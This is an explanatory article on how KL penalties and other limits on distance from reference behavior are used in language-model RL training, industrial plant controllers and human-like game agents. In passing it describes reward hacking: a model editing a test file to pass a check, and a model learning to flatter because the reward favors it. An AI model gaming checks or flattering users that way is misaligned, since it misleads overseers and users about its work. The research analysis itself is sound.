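To see when a reward model stops being a good guide, researchers need to know the true reward throughout training, but human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its labels on pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained language models against these smaller models and measured the result with the gold model.

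The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed the curve

gold score = d × (a − b ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data, and the starting model's score is zero. The curve peaks where ln d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero where ln d = a/b. The second distance is e times the first, and since KL is the square of d, the whole gain is gone at about 7.4 times the divergence that gave the best result. Larger reward models and more training labels raised the peak. If the small model's errors had been independent of the true reward and normally distributed, the gold score would never have fallen, so the errors must have had some other form, such as the heavy tails that a later section takes up.

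Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of the KL penalty. At any given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without it. A stronger penalty only made training end at an earlier point on the same curve of gold score against divergence, an effect they compare to early stopping. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores, so they left it out of all their other experiments. They warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. If it holds generally, a developer who can measure the true score gains as much by stopping training at its peak as by using a penalty.

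Divergence was also a poor measure for comparing methods. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. The divergence is ln n − (n−1)/n, which is only 10 nats for 60,000 answers. Reinforcement learning diverged far more to reach the same gold score, and it also diverged more before the score declined. A divergence limit that is safe for one method may therefore be wrong for another.

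### Why developers dropped the penalty

The case for the penalty was strongest when a learned reward model supplied the score. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) compared a learned reward model with an exact check on arithmetic puzzles. With the exact check and no penalty, the language model kept improving. With the reward model, it improved for 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level as it began to write kinds of answers absent from the reward model's training data. A KL penalty didn't solve the problem, because a strong one blocked learning and a weak one let performance drop.

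By then developers were turning to verifiable rewards, which are based on checks of the model's answers, for mathematics and programming. These checks work just as well on unfamiliar text, so developers no longer need to keep the policy near the data that trained a reward model. Lambert considers verifiable rewards much less prone to over-optimization. The exceptions are checks that a model can get around, such as the editable test file in Damani and colleagues' puzzle task. When the check is sound, the penalty also holds back real improvements. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, accuracy in mathematics fell as β rose.

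*GLM-5* (2026), which describes a large model for programming and agent work, reports removing the KL term from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". Its objective for agent tasks has no KL term either. But training in several stages eroded skills from earlier ones, so the developers added a final stage in which saved models from those earlier stages act as teachers. For each token the model writes, the reward is the log-ratio of the teacher's probability to the model's own. This is the KL penalty from the training step above, without the task reward and with an earlier model as the reference.

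*Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, whose developer, Moonshot AI, released its weights in July. According to Lambert, Moonshot's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy. However, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that the loss used for the 2025 Kimi models contains an implicit KL penalty toward a recent version of the policy. In both accounts, nothing ties the model to a fixed starting point.

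Lambert and colleagues tested the trade-off directly in TMax, a training recipe they published in 2026 for agents that work in a computer terminal. A small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets β to zero. Shah and colleagues found the penalty more helpful on mathematics and number puzzles. When answers came from versions of the model up to ten updates old, training without a penalty was unstable, and a β of only 0.005 stabilized it as long as the KL estimate was in a suitable position. Their tasks needed a single answer, whereas TMax's agents take many turns. TMax's instabilities appeared only in interactions of at least five turns and grew past ten.

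### Limits on drift from the sampler

The collapses in long agent tasks have a different cause from reward hacking. Each update assumes that the samples came from the policy being trained, which is only approximately true in large systems. Some machines generate the answers while others update the model, so a long task may begin under one version of the model and end under another. Even with identical weights, the two sets of machines can compute slightly different probabilities. In one case, performance dropped drastically within a few updates, and GLM-5's developers traced the failure to an operation that did not always select the same pieces of earlier text.

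The program can correct for the mismatch by weighting each token by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it. If the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the current policy gives it 0.02, the token gets a weight of 20, and a few such tokens can dominate an update. Developers now limit this ratio instead of the distance from a reference. The reasoning stage of GLM-5's training excludes any token whose probabilities on the training and sampling machines differ by more than a factor of two. For agent tasks, the training excludes tokens whose ratio between the current policy and the sampler falls outside a set interval, and it discards whole answers if the model version that began them is too old.

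A ratio for one token is a noisy measure of how far two policies differ, and it is noisiest for rare tokens. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead computes the KL divergence exactly at each position, over the whole vocabulary, and drops an answer if the divergence at any position exceeds a limit. The extra computation is manageable because the program already has both sets of probabilities. A small divergence from the sampler does not show that training is making progress. In a web-research task in *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (2026), two methods ended at nearly the same divergence, about 0.0033 nats, but one had changed the model much more and earned a higher reward.

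Like any trust region whose center moves, these limits don't cap the model's total distance from the starting model. If the reward favors flattery, they help the model learn to flatter without training collapsing.

### Staying close without a penalty

A model trained without a penalty may still stay fairly close to where it started. Lambert reports on *RL's Razor*, in which Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on examples. Many policies can solve a new task, and reinforcement learning tended to find ones with a small KL divergence from the original model. At equal performance on the new task, it also preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. The researchers attribute the difference entirely to reinforcement learning's use of the model's own samples. Its updates can only make some of the model's existing answers more likely than others, while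 supervised training can pull the model toward text it would almost never have written.

The divergence also predicted how much a model forgot. A curve fitted to the divergence alone accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The researchers measured the divergence on prompts from the new task, so a developer could estimate the damage to old skills without testing them. They used the forward KL, which is more sensitive to behavior the model has dropped than the reverse KL in the usual penalty.

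This gives developers a reason to monitor divergence even if they don't penalize it. The finding is weaker evidence about reward hacking, because it concerns policies that solve the new task as the reward defines it. If editing a test file is the nearest way to a high reward, a tendency to find nearby solutions will favor the edit. Forgetting is also a loss of measured skills, and a model can pick up a harmful habit without losing any skills.

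### References that move

Some recent training methods bring the reference back but update it as the model trains. Liu and colleagues describe two ways to address the slow learning that a fixed reference causes. DAPO drops the penalty, while ProRL keeps it and periodically replaces the reference with a newer version of the policy. *EMA Policy Gradient* uses a running average of the model's recent weights as the reference, so the reference trails smoothly behind the policy.

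Huang and colleagues offered a theoretical reason for such resets in November 2026. They constructed a problem in which the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Ordinary reinforcement learning drives the probability of that answer almost to zero before it recovers, while the average reward rises throughout. The largest updates often go to answers the model already gives frequently, so a common good answer can displace a rarer one that is best. The model then hardly ever samples the best answer, so it has little to learn from and recovery takes exponentially many steps.

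A KL penalty toward the starting model doesn't prevent the best answer from becoming extremely rare during training. Training can end near the best policy only if the penalty's weight β is small, and a small β noticeably counteracts the decline only after the answer is already extremely rare. Resetting the reference to the latest policy allows a much larger β, because each round needs only a small improvement. Huang and colleagues prove that several methods with such resets reach a nearly optimal policy, and that the training required depends on how often the starting model gave the best answers. The proof covers a simplified model in which training adjusts only a last layer on top of fixed features.

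The best answer in this theory is the one with the highest reward, which in the poem example is the flattery.

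## How the penalty is used in plant control

Developers of language models can drop the penalty when a reliable check scores every new answer, but engineers who train a plant controller on data from the plant's historian get no such feedback on new actions. They therefore keep some limit on how far the controller can depart from recorded operation, though they often measure that departure with something other than KL divergence.

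### How small errors grow in offline learning

The overestimates described earlier, which offline training passes from each step to the one before, can grow large. With ten equally good damper settings, the best-looking one appears about 1.54 standard deviations better than it is. Suppose each round of training brings fresh errors with a standard deviation of σ, and let the discount factor γ be the weight on reward one step later. The lasting overestimate B then satisfies

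B = γ (B + 1.54σ), so B = 1.54γσ / (1 − γ)

B is about 14σ when γ is 0.9 and about 50σ when γ is 0.97, which gives more weight to the distant future. B affects which action looks best only because it varies between actions. Errors are larger for actions that lead to unfamiliar states than for actions that lead to well-recorded ones, so the controller tends to choose actions that lead to unfamiliar states.

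*Overcoming Model Bias for Robust Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler, 2020) measured how much damage this can do. The tests used the Industrial Benchmark, a simulator with the delays, noise and conflicting goals common in plants. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. DDPG, a standard algorithm that does not limit how far a policy departs from the data, was trained on 100,000 steps recorded from a mediocre controller. Its policies scored about −960, even when up to 80% of the recorded actions were random. The paper's own method, MOOSE, penalizes combinations of state and action that would be unusual in the records, and it scored between −83 and −69 on the same data. DDPG improved to −178 when all of the recorded actions were random, which made the data cover many more settings. This is consistent with missing data having caused most of the damage.

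MOOSE learns a model of the plant from the records and tests policies on that model, instead of fitting a value function. This avoids the compounding described above but leaves a similar problem, because a policy can earn a high simulated reward by steering the plant into states where the model's errors inflate that reward.

KL divergence is an awkward measure of distance for plant controllers. Engineers usually want a controller that always takes the same action in the same state, because random actions on a live plant require extra safety provisions. Such a controller puts all its probability on one valve setting, so its KL divergence from a bell curve of operators' settings is infinite. The divergence in the earlier valve example was finite only because the controller's settings varied as much as the operators' did. Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler also object that a KL penalty can keep a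 controller too close to the policy it is supposed to improve on. They wanted the controller to choose freely among actions that the records support, however often operators took each one.

They also tested BRAC, an offline algorithm with a KL penalty. On the mediocre controller's data it scored between −114 and −99, far better than DDPG but worse than MOOSE. They suspect that BRAC's bell-curve model of the original controller fitted the data badly and that its sampled estimates of the KL divergence were too noisy. The comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, because BRAC also relies on a value function, which MOOSE doesn't use.

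Whatever measure they use, engineers have to choose the strength of the penalty, and offline learning gives them no good way to do so. In supervised learning, they can hold back some of the data and see which setting predicts it best. Data held back from a historian can't show how a new controller would perform, because it contains only the old controller's actions. A method that worked well on one plant's records may also fail on another's. CQL, a widely used offline algorithm, had the best earlier result on one of the benchmark's datasets but scored −292 on another, where three other methods scored between −130 and −110.

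### LION's dial

Swazinna and colleagues at Siemens responded to this problem by letting the operator choose the penalty's strength while the controller is running. Their method, LION, trains a single policy that takes as input the state of the plant and a number λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the policy should imitate the original controller, and at λ = 1 it should maximize reward with no penalty.

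Training begins with a clone of the original controller and four models of the plant, all fitted to the records. The program picks a starting state from the records and a value of λ, lets the policy run for 100 steps on the models, and adjusts it to reduce the loss

L = −Σ γᵗ [ λ e(sₜ, aₜ) − (1 − λ) p(aₜ) ]

Here e is the lowest of the four models' predictions of the reward, and p is the squared distance between the policy's action and the clone's. Taking the lowest prediction gives some protection against a single model overestimating the reward. With the average instead, performance near λ = 1 fell more steeply on data from the better controllers.

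Dividing the bracket by λ gives the familiar form of reward minus a weighted distance, where the weight is (1 − λ)/λ. The weight is 4 at λ = 0.2, 1 at λ = 0.5 and about 0.1 at λ = 0.9. Suppose operators keep a valve at 50%, each further point of opening adds 2 to the reward, and p is the squared distance in points. The best move is then to open the valve by a further λ/(1 − λ) points. Raising λ from 0.10 to 0.15 increases the opening by less than a tenth of a point, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 increases it by 10 points. Rewards on a real plant eventually level off, but equal steps in λ can still change behavior by very unequal amounts.

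Two details of the training make λ = 0 a reliable starting point. The program draws λ mostly from values near 0 and 1, because the policy imitated the original controller less accurately when λ was drawn uniformly. It also includes a training term that compares the policy at λ = 0 directly with the recorded actions. Without this term, the policy copied the clone in simulated states that the plant had never visited, and its behavior drifted away from the original controller's.

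Swazinna and colleagues propose that operators start at λ = 0 and check that the controller behaves as the old one did. They then raise λ in small steps for as long as they are comfortable with the result, and go back to the last good value if performance drops. To test this routine without operators, the researchers raised λ by 0.05 at a time and stopped at the first drop. They tried the same procedure on MOPO, an earlier method that needs a separately trained policy for each strength of its penalty:

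| Source of the records | Random actions in the records | λ at which LION stopped | LION's score | MOPO's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad controller | 40% | 1.0 | −102.4 | −107.2 |
| Mediocre controller | None | 0.2 | −70.8 | −87.8 |
| Optimized controller | 60% | 0.35 | −58.9 | −72.4 |

The best amount of freedom varied widely. When the original policy was bad and the data were varied, the stopping rule removed the penalty. When the original policy was decent and the data contained no random actions, there was little room for improvement. MOPO did worse partly because a small change in the penalty sometimes made its policies behave very differently, so the stopping rule ended the search early. LION uses a single network that covers every degree of closeness to the original policy, and its behavior tends to change smoothly from one degree to the next.

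Across all 16 of the benchmark's datasets, the distance from the original controller rose steadily with λ, and performance usually rose to a single peak and then fell. At the best value of λ, LION matched or beat the best earlier method on 13 datasets and came close on the other three. This comparison favors LION because the researchers picked its best setting after seeing the scores but ran the earlier methods only at their standard settings. The stopping rule is a fairer test, but they report its results for only three datasets. All the records came from scripted controllers rather than human operators.

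The routine also depends on operators being able to see quickly that a new setting is worse. The simulator gave a score for each λ at once. On a boiler, efficiency responds within the hour, but damage to the tubes may take months to appear, and by then the operators may have raised λ several more times. Even if the controller's behavior changes smoothly with λ, operators may not be able to predict what it will do at a given setting, which a later section discusses.

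In *Learning Control Policies for Variable Objectives from Offline Data*, another Siemens group, Weber, Swazinna and colleagues (2023), trained a policy that takes the weights of its goals as an input, so an operator can change them without retraining. Their example is a gas turbine operator who wants maximum power when demand is high and lower emissions or less wear at other times. Changing the weights lets the operator correct a reward that has the wrong priorities, whereas LION's dial can only reduce that reward's influence. However, the method has no penalty for leaving familiar behavior, and the researchers trained the policy on data from random actions that covered the range of possible settings, which few plants have.

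### HOFLON and the region of recorded experience

LION compares each action with what one cloned controller would have done. Durkin and colleagues, from Imperial College London and Shell, instead penalize any combination of state and action that looks unlike the records. For the two shifts that run a valve at 45% and 55%, a clone trained on squared error outputs 50%, while a penalty based on a good model of the recorded region would discourage 50% and allow both shifts' settings.

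The HOFLON method measures distance from the region covered by the records with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. For a simulated chemical reactor, the network compresses 11 measurements and actions into four numbers. It can rebuild combinations like those in the records quite accurately because it has learned how the measurements and actions relate to each other. It usually rebuilds unfamiliar combinations badly, so the reconstruction error serves as the distance from the region.

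HOFLON also keeps value errors from compounding. Start-ups and product changes have a beginning and an end, so the researchers could add up the reward that followed each recorded action and fit the value function to those totals. Training doesn't take a maximum over untried actions. The estimate is roughly the value of taking one action and then continuing as the old controllers did.

A maximum does come in when the controller runs. At each step, a search program looks for the action a with the highest value of

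Q(s, a) − w₁ D(s, a) − w₂ ‖a − a_last‖²

where Q is the estimated value, D is the reconstruction error and a_last is the previous action. The search can still find actions that Q overrates, and w₁ D makes them less attractive the further they lie from the records. In the reactor study, Q accounted for 96% of the variation in held-out data. That is little reassurance about unfamiliar actions, because the held-out data came from the same controllers as the rest.

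The last term discourages abrupt moves, which wear out valves and can upset the process. Engineers call this move suppression. They used it long before offline learning, in model predictive control, which uses a model of the plant to predict the effects of possible actions and choose among them. The reference for move suppression is the controller's previous action, so the penalty limits how fast the setting changes but not how far. In the example of the valve that gains 2 in reward per point, the penalty could be the square of each movement in points. Starting from the operators' usual 50%, a controller that looks one step ahead would then open the valve by 1 point at every decision and reach 70% after 20 decisions. If the penalty instead applied to the distance from 50%, the controller would stop at 51%.

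Durkin and colleagues tested HOFLON on two simulated processes. In the first, the controller starts up a polymer reactor, adjusting the feed of a chemical that starts the reaction and the temperature of the coolant every half hour. It has to bring the polymer to a target concentration while holding the reactor near 350 K, and the reaction releases enough heat to run out of control. Over 100 start-ups, HOFLON averaged a total reward of 13,044. The recorded runs averaged 10,135, and implicit Q-learning, a leading offline method that never estimates the value of an unrecorded action, averaged 10,583.

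Implicit Q-learning builds its policy by imitating the recorded actions, with more weight on the better ones. Each weight is the exponential of the action's estimated advantage divided by a coefficient, the same form of weighting that gives the best policy under a KL penalty. The method varied less from run to run than the old controllers did, but it tracked the polymer target slightly worse. Durkin and colleagues think it missed good actions just outside the records, which HOFLON can take if the estimated gain outweighs the penalty. HOFLON can therefore also take a bad action if its gain is overestimated by enough, and they acknowledge that their penalty reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

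In the second simulation, a paper machine switches from paper weighing 64 grams per square meter to a heavier grade of 102 grams with more mineral filler. HOFLON again earned the highest reward. It controlled filler and moisture more accurately than the old controllers, but paper weight slightly less accurately. This trade-off follows from the weights in the objective. The researchers set w₁ to 0.08 and w₂ to 0.04 for the reactor, and to 0.45 and 0.0036 for the paper machine. They call choosing the weights a practical challenge, since the terms have different scales and affect one another through the plant.

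Durkin and colleagues report that HOFLON's average reward in both simulations was higher than that of even the best recorded run. But the recorded runs came from simple automatic controllers with randomly varied settings, and many were sluggish or oscillated. A skilled crew or model predictive control would be harder to beat. The researchers didn't compare HOFLON with model predictive control, although they cite polyethylene plants where it made product changes 25 to 50% faster.

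Staying close to the records can also preserve their faults. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues found in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) that offline controllers for a similar reactor could settle slightly away from the target and perform worse near it. They added a step that adjusts each proposed action, before it reaches the plant, in the direction that lowers a learned cost function. The function is convex in the action, so the adjustment can't get stuck in a false minimum. In simulation, the corrected controllers stayed stable and could outperform conventional ones.

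### Advice for boiler operators

Zhan and colleagues used offline learning to build DeepThermal, a system deployed at four large coal-fired power plants in China. It recommends settings for about 100 valves, dampers and other controls, which the researchers merged into 30 to 50 actions per plant. It learns from both the plant's records and simulated operation, and its designers focused mainly on deciding which simulated experience to trust.

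The simulator is a neural network arranged like the plant, with successive parts for grinding the coal, burning it and making steam. The program tests each simulated step by adding small random changes to the inputs and measuring how much the prediction changes. If it changes a lot, the simulator is probably unreliable there, and the program discards the step. Zhan and colleagues didn't want to discard every step outside the records, because a simulator can predict well where there are few records if the pattern there is simple.

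For the remaining steps, a second neural network estimates how densely the records cover that combination of state and action. Above a threshold, the reward stays as predicted. Below it, the program reduces the reward:

penalized reward = predicted reward / (1 + κ × shortfall)

The shortfall is how far the density score falls below the threshold, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. With κ at 5, the value the researchers used in separate benchmark tests, a shortfall of 0.2 halves the reward and a shortfall of 1 cuts it to a sixth. Unlike a KL penalty, this penalty is exactly zero throughout the well-recorded region, so the controller can choose freely among familiar actions, whether or not they are common.

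The threshold is a percentile of the recorded data's scores. In tests on a simulated running robot, the 10th percentile worked better when the data were varied and the simulator was good, while the 40th worked better when the data were narrower. At the 40th percentile, two-fifths of the recorded actions would count as unfamiliar.

DeepThermal handles safety limits on load, pressure and temperature separately. It estimates the future cost of violations and raises the weight on that cost during training whenever the average exceeds a limit, much as some language-model developers adjust β toward a target. Bloor and colleagues warn that meeting constraints on average is typically not enough for engineering systems. A controller that badly exceeds a pressure limit for one hour a week may still have a low average cost.

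The operators at these plants were a further safeguard, because they made the changes by hand and could ignore advice that looked wrong. DeepThermal showed them the current value of each control above the recommended one, and marked large differences in red and medium ones in yellow. A penalty inside the training program can't show operators how far a recommendation is from their current settings.

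Zhan and colleagues report six tests at two of the plants, each lasting between one and about two hours. Combustion efficiency rose above its starting value in every test, with peak gains ranging from 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points. In the best case, it went from 93.34% to 93.99%, while nitrogen oxides fell by about 8%. In the three tests at the Nanning plant, the oxygen in the flue gas also fell, as in the earlier example of a boiler that departs from its operators' usual margin.

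These figures probably overstate the lasting gain. Each is the largest improvement seen during a test, and the highest of many fluctuating readings is usually above their average, for the same reason that the best-looking damper setting is usually overrated. Among 60 independent readings, the highest is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. The tests also had no comparison period without advice to operators, so changes in the coal or the load could account for part of the difference. Still, unburned carbon in the ash or the exhaust gas temperature also fell in these tests, which suggests that combustion did improve.

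Equipment wears, so the designers planned to retrain DeepThermal every few months on new records. If operators have followed its advice, those records reflect that advice as well as the operators' own practice. The familiar region then moves with each retraining, like the reference of a valve controller that starts every round from its latest policy. Staying near the operators' original practice would require keeping the old records as a fixed reference, even though they describe equipment in a different condition.

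### A chemical plant with a different kind of reference

In 2023, ENEOS Materials went further than DeepThermal when it formally adopted FKDPP, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to run a distillation column directly at a Japanese chemical plant. The controller apparently has no penalty for departing from what operators did. Yokogawa (2023), which supplied the system, calls this the first such adoption in the world. Yokogawa developed the algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018, according to Digital Refining's *Yokogawa and JSR use AI to autonomously control a chemical plant*.

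FKDPP stands for Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming. Dynamic policy programming subtracts a KL penalty from the reward (*Goal-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration for Robotic Cloth Manipulation*, 2022) to make policy updates smooth. The reference appears to be the policy from the previous round of training, not a model of the operators. If so, the penalty works like the trust regions in language-model training, and the final controller can behave very differently from the operators.

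The engineers on the ENEOS project had less need for a reference policy based on operators' actions because they could train the controller on more than recorded actions. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, part of Yokogawa-sponsored conference coverage, describes how they built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller in it. Operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. The engineers reviewed the controller's actions in the simulator and went back to training if its behavior was hard to explain or its energy savings were unclear.

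For the next six months, the controller only produced recommendations, which operators reviewed and typed in if they accepted them. It then adjusted the valves directly within rule-based limits. The plant's existing alarms and automatic shutdowns stayed active, and operators could switch the controller off. In early 2022 it ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product that missed its specification. By 2026 it had been running for more than four years.

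Yokogawa reports that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control, counting the steam that had served to maintain the liquid level. A saving of that size would be hard to achieve by closely imitating the operators. The ENEOS manager who presented the project said the long review helped them understand and trust the controller. These are the companies' own accounts of one column, chosen because it had a clear goal and useful data, but they suggest that people can become familiar with a controller by watching it work, even if it was never trained to stay close to their own habits.

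### Plants and language models compared

The penalties in the two fields differ most in who can adjust them. An operator can turn LION's dial during a shift, and engineers could change HOFLON's weights without retraining because the search program applies them at every decision. A language model's developers normally set the penalty's strength before anyone uses the model.

| | Plant controllers | Language models |
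|---|---|---|
| Source of the reference | Recorded actions, or the region of states and actions in the historian; for FKDPP, apparently the previous policy | A frozen copy of the starting model, or a recent version of the policy |
| Form of distance | Squared distance between actions, reconstruction error or estimated data density; sometimes KL divergence | KL divergence, usually estimated from sampled text |
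| Main error guarded against | Wrong values or simulated outcomes where records are missing | A reward model that overrates some answers |
| Who sets the strength | Engineers; with LION, operators | Developers, sometimes through a feedback rule |
| When the strength can change | During operation for LION and HOFLON; at retraining for DeepThermal | During training |

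## Whether closeness to human behavior makes a system predictable

The operators of the ENEOS column learned how their controller behaves by reviewing its recommendations for six months. A controller that stays close to the operators' own habits should need less review, because they already know roughly what it will do. A short calculation makes this argument precise and shows that it depends on two assumptions.

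### What the penalty limits

Suppose an operator forecasts a controller's next action by giving each possible action a probability. The usual measure of surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the operator gave to the action the controller takes. An action forecast at 50% has a surprise of 0.7 nats, and one forecast at 1% has a surprise of 4.6.

If the operator forecasts with the reference policy q while the controller follows the policy p, the average surprise is

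−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

The first term on the right is the policy's entropy. Even an observer who knew the policy perfectly would have this much surprise, because the policy is random. The second term is KL(p‖q), the divergence in the penalty, so the penalty applies directly to the extra surprise of an observer who expects the old behavior.

In the poem example, an observer who expects the reference policy's replies has an average surprise of 0.65 nats before training. With β at 1, this rises to 1.84 nats, made up of 1.09 of entropy and 0.75 of divergence. With β at 0.5, the model flatters 91% of the time and its entropy is only 0.34 nats, so anyone who has read a few of its replies can guess the next one. An observer who still expects the reference policy's replies has an average surprise of 4.29 nats.

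Surprise can also fall as a policy moves away from the reference. If the model always gave the plain critique, its most common reply, the divergence and the average surprise would both be 0.36 nats, about half the average surprise that the reference policy itself causes. Regular behavior can still be bad, as a later section shows with an agent that became simpler and worse.

The calculation concerns averages, so it allows rare but very surprising actions. Suppose a controller acts as the operators do 99% of the time, and otherwise takes an action that they take once in a million times. Its divergence from the operators' policy is only 0.08 nats, but the surprise of each such action is 13.8 nats.

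The argument assumes that the observer's expectations match the reference policy. A penalty can keep a controller close to the plant's records but still leave it far from what a particular operator expects. In the plant where one shift runs a valve at 45% and another at 55%, each with a standard deviation of 2 points, a controller that reproduces the mixture exactly has zero divergence from the records. An operator from the first shift who expects that shift's practice will still experience about 5.6 nats of extra surprise on average.

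The argument also depends on the observer caring more about actions than about their results. An operator may foresee each small movement of a damper but not the oxygen level an hour later. The section after next discusses this problem.

### Search that stays close to human play

Most of the evidence about human-like optimizers comes from games, where researchers have millions of recorded human moves. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) wanted programs that play both well and like people. Programs trained only against copies of themselves often find strong moves that people struggle to understand, while programs trained to imitate people choose familiar moves but play worse than the people they copy.

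Their method, piKL, uses a clone as the reference policy. Before each move, the program searches possible continuations to estimate how good each option is, then weighs those estimates against a KL penalty for departing from the clone.

In chess, a clone of players rated about 1900 on a popular website matched their moves 53.2% of the time. Adding search with a suitable penalty raised this to 54.3%, while search with a weak penalty lowered it to 52.4%. In Go, the clone matched professionals' moves 57.8% of the time, and the best search setting reached 58.5%. A little search can therefore make a program both stronger and more human, because good players look ahead and a clone that reacts only to the current position misses some of what they find.

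Jacob and colleagues also tested piKL on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for Europe and move simultaneously. They used the version without messages, in which players can signal cooperation only through their moves. With β at 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as the clone did, and it scored 1.4 times as much as the clone when playing against copies of the clone. DORA, a program trained by self-play with no human data, predicted only 29.1% of human orders.

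In the long run, piKL's divergence from the clone provably can't exceed roughly D/β, where D is an upper bound on the reward. The program could always copy the clone and incur no penalty, so it has no reason to accept a penalty larger than the most it could gain. By the surprise identity, D/β also limits the extra surprise of an observer who expects the clone. Diplomacy scores run from 0 to 1, so the limit is 10 nats per turn when β is 0.1. When β is 0.0001, the limit is 10,000 nats, which is too loose to be useful, although the actual divergence may be far smaller.

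The accuracy figures measure how well the program forecasts people, but an operator wants to know how well people can forecast the program. If the program uses its own policy to forecast people, its extra surprise is KL(reference‖policy), the forward direction. In the earlier example of a controller that spends half its time on an action operators almost never take, the controller would forecast the operators with only 0.7 nats of extra surprise. Operators who used their own habits to forecast the controller would have 6.2 nats of extra surprise.

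### Diplomacy and Hanabi with people

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built piKL into training and tested the result against people. In the test, 62 people played 200 anonymous games, each with six people and one program, so an equal share of the score would be about 14%. Two versions of the new agent, Diplodocus, averaged 27% and 26%. An agent trained to do as well as possible against clones of human players, with no penalty on its own moves, averaged 23%, and DORA averaged 13%. Because each figure has a standard error of 3 or 4 points, Bakhtin and colleagues don't claim that the tournament alone shows Diplodocus to be better than the 23% agent, but its lead over DORA is wide.

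Little of Diplodocus's success in the tournament came from a strong penalty on its own play. When planning, it assumed that the other players stayed close to human habits to varying degrees, with β from 0.0001 to 0.1. After the first turn, it chose its own moves with β at 0.0001, the weakest penalty in that range. The tournament is good evidence that an agent does better among people if it expects them to act like people, but it is much weaker evidence on whether those people could predict what Diplodocus would do.

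Bakhtin and colleagues asked three expert players to review games without knowing which agent had played. One expert found the version trained with the stronger penalty the most human-like, "a boring human, but a human nonetheless". The same expert preferred to cooperate with the other version, partly because it seemed "quite predictable in what motivates it to change alliances". This expert associated human-likeness with one agent and predictability with the other. The expert added that predictability might make an agent exploitable, so an agent in a competitive game may have good reason to be hard to predict. The other two experts each preferred to work with the version they found most human-like, but they chose different versions. These are three opinions, each based on seven games per agent.

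In Hanabi, a fully cooperative card game, two partners build sequences of cards for a shared score of up to 25. Each can see the other's cards but not their own, and they can exchange only a limited number of hints, so they rely heavily on shared conventions about what a hint implies. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, used about 240,000 games from an online site to build an agent called piKL3. They first modeled human players of different strengths, then trained a partner for those models with a penalty for departing from human play. During games, a search corrected serious mistakes while staying close to the trained partner's policy. The comparison agent was trained without a penalty to play with a simple model that imitated human players.

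In the first experiment, 56 volunteers each played with a human expert and with both agents, without knowing which partner was which. They averaged 17.18 points with piKL3, 16.73 with the comparison agent and 14.54 with the experts. The difference between the two agents was well within the margin of error. piKL3 led by about 25 points over all 56 games, and 20 of those points came from the two volunteers who were new to the game.

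The expert volunteers scored 23.14 points with other experts, 19.29 with piKL3 and 16.93 with the comparison agent. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts are more predictable to one another because they use a few well-known sets of conventions, and note that they tend to play on sites other than the one that supplied the training data. If so, piKL3 was staying close to the habits of a different group of players from the experts it was paired with, much like the controller that mixes two shifts.

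In the second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games and knew which one they were playing with. They averaged 22.23 points with piKL3 and got a perfect score in 32% of games, compared with 21.21 points and 23% with the other agent. Neither difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.097 for average score and 0.058 for perfect scores). The researchers couldn't test each part of piKL3 separately, so the better human models or the search may account for some of the gain. Repeated play also gave the experts time to learn each agent's habits. A higher score could mean that the experts understood piKL3 better, that piKL3 interpreted their moves better, or that it made fewer blunders.

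### Half an hour of human driving

Road traffic is more like a plant than a card game is, because a misunderstanding can injure someone. A car trained only among copies of itself may adopt conventions that work for the copies but confuse everyone else. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tested how much human driving data is needed to prevent this.

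Their simulated cars earned 1 point for reaching a destination and lost 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The reward contained nothing about lanes, following distance or giving way. Each policy trained for 20 billion steps, equal to about 63 years of driving. For some policies the researchers added a penalty for departing from a clone of human drivers, fitted to between 10 minutes and 30 hours of recordings from Waymo's vehicles. They then placed one car under the policy's control in each of 10,000 new nine-second scenes, while all the other road users repeated their recorded movements:

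| Human driving behind the penalty | All collisions | Collisions at fault | Left the road | Reached the goal without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

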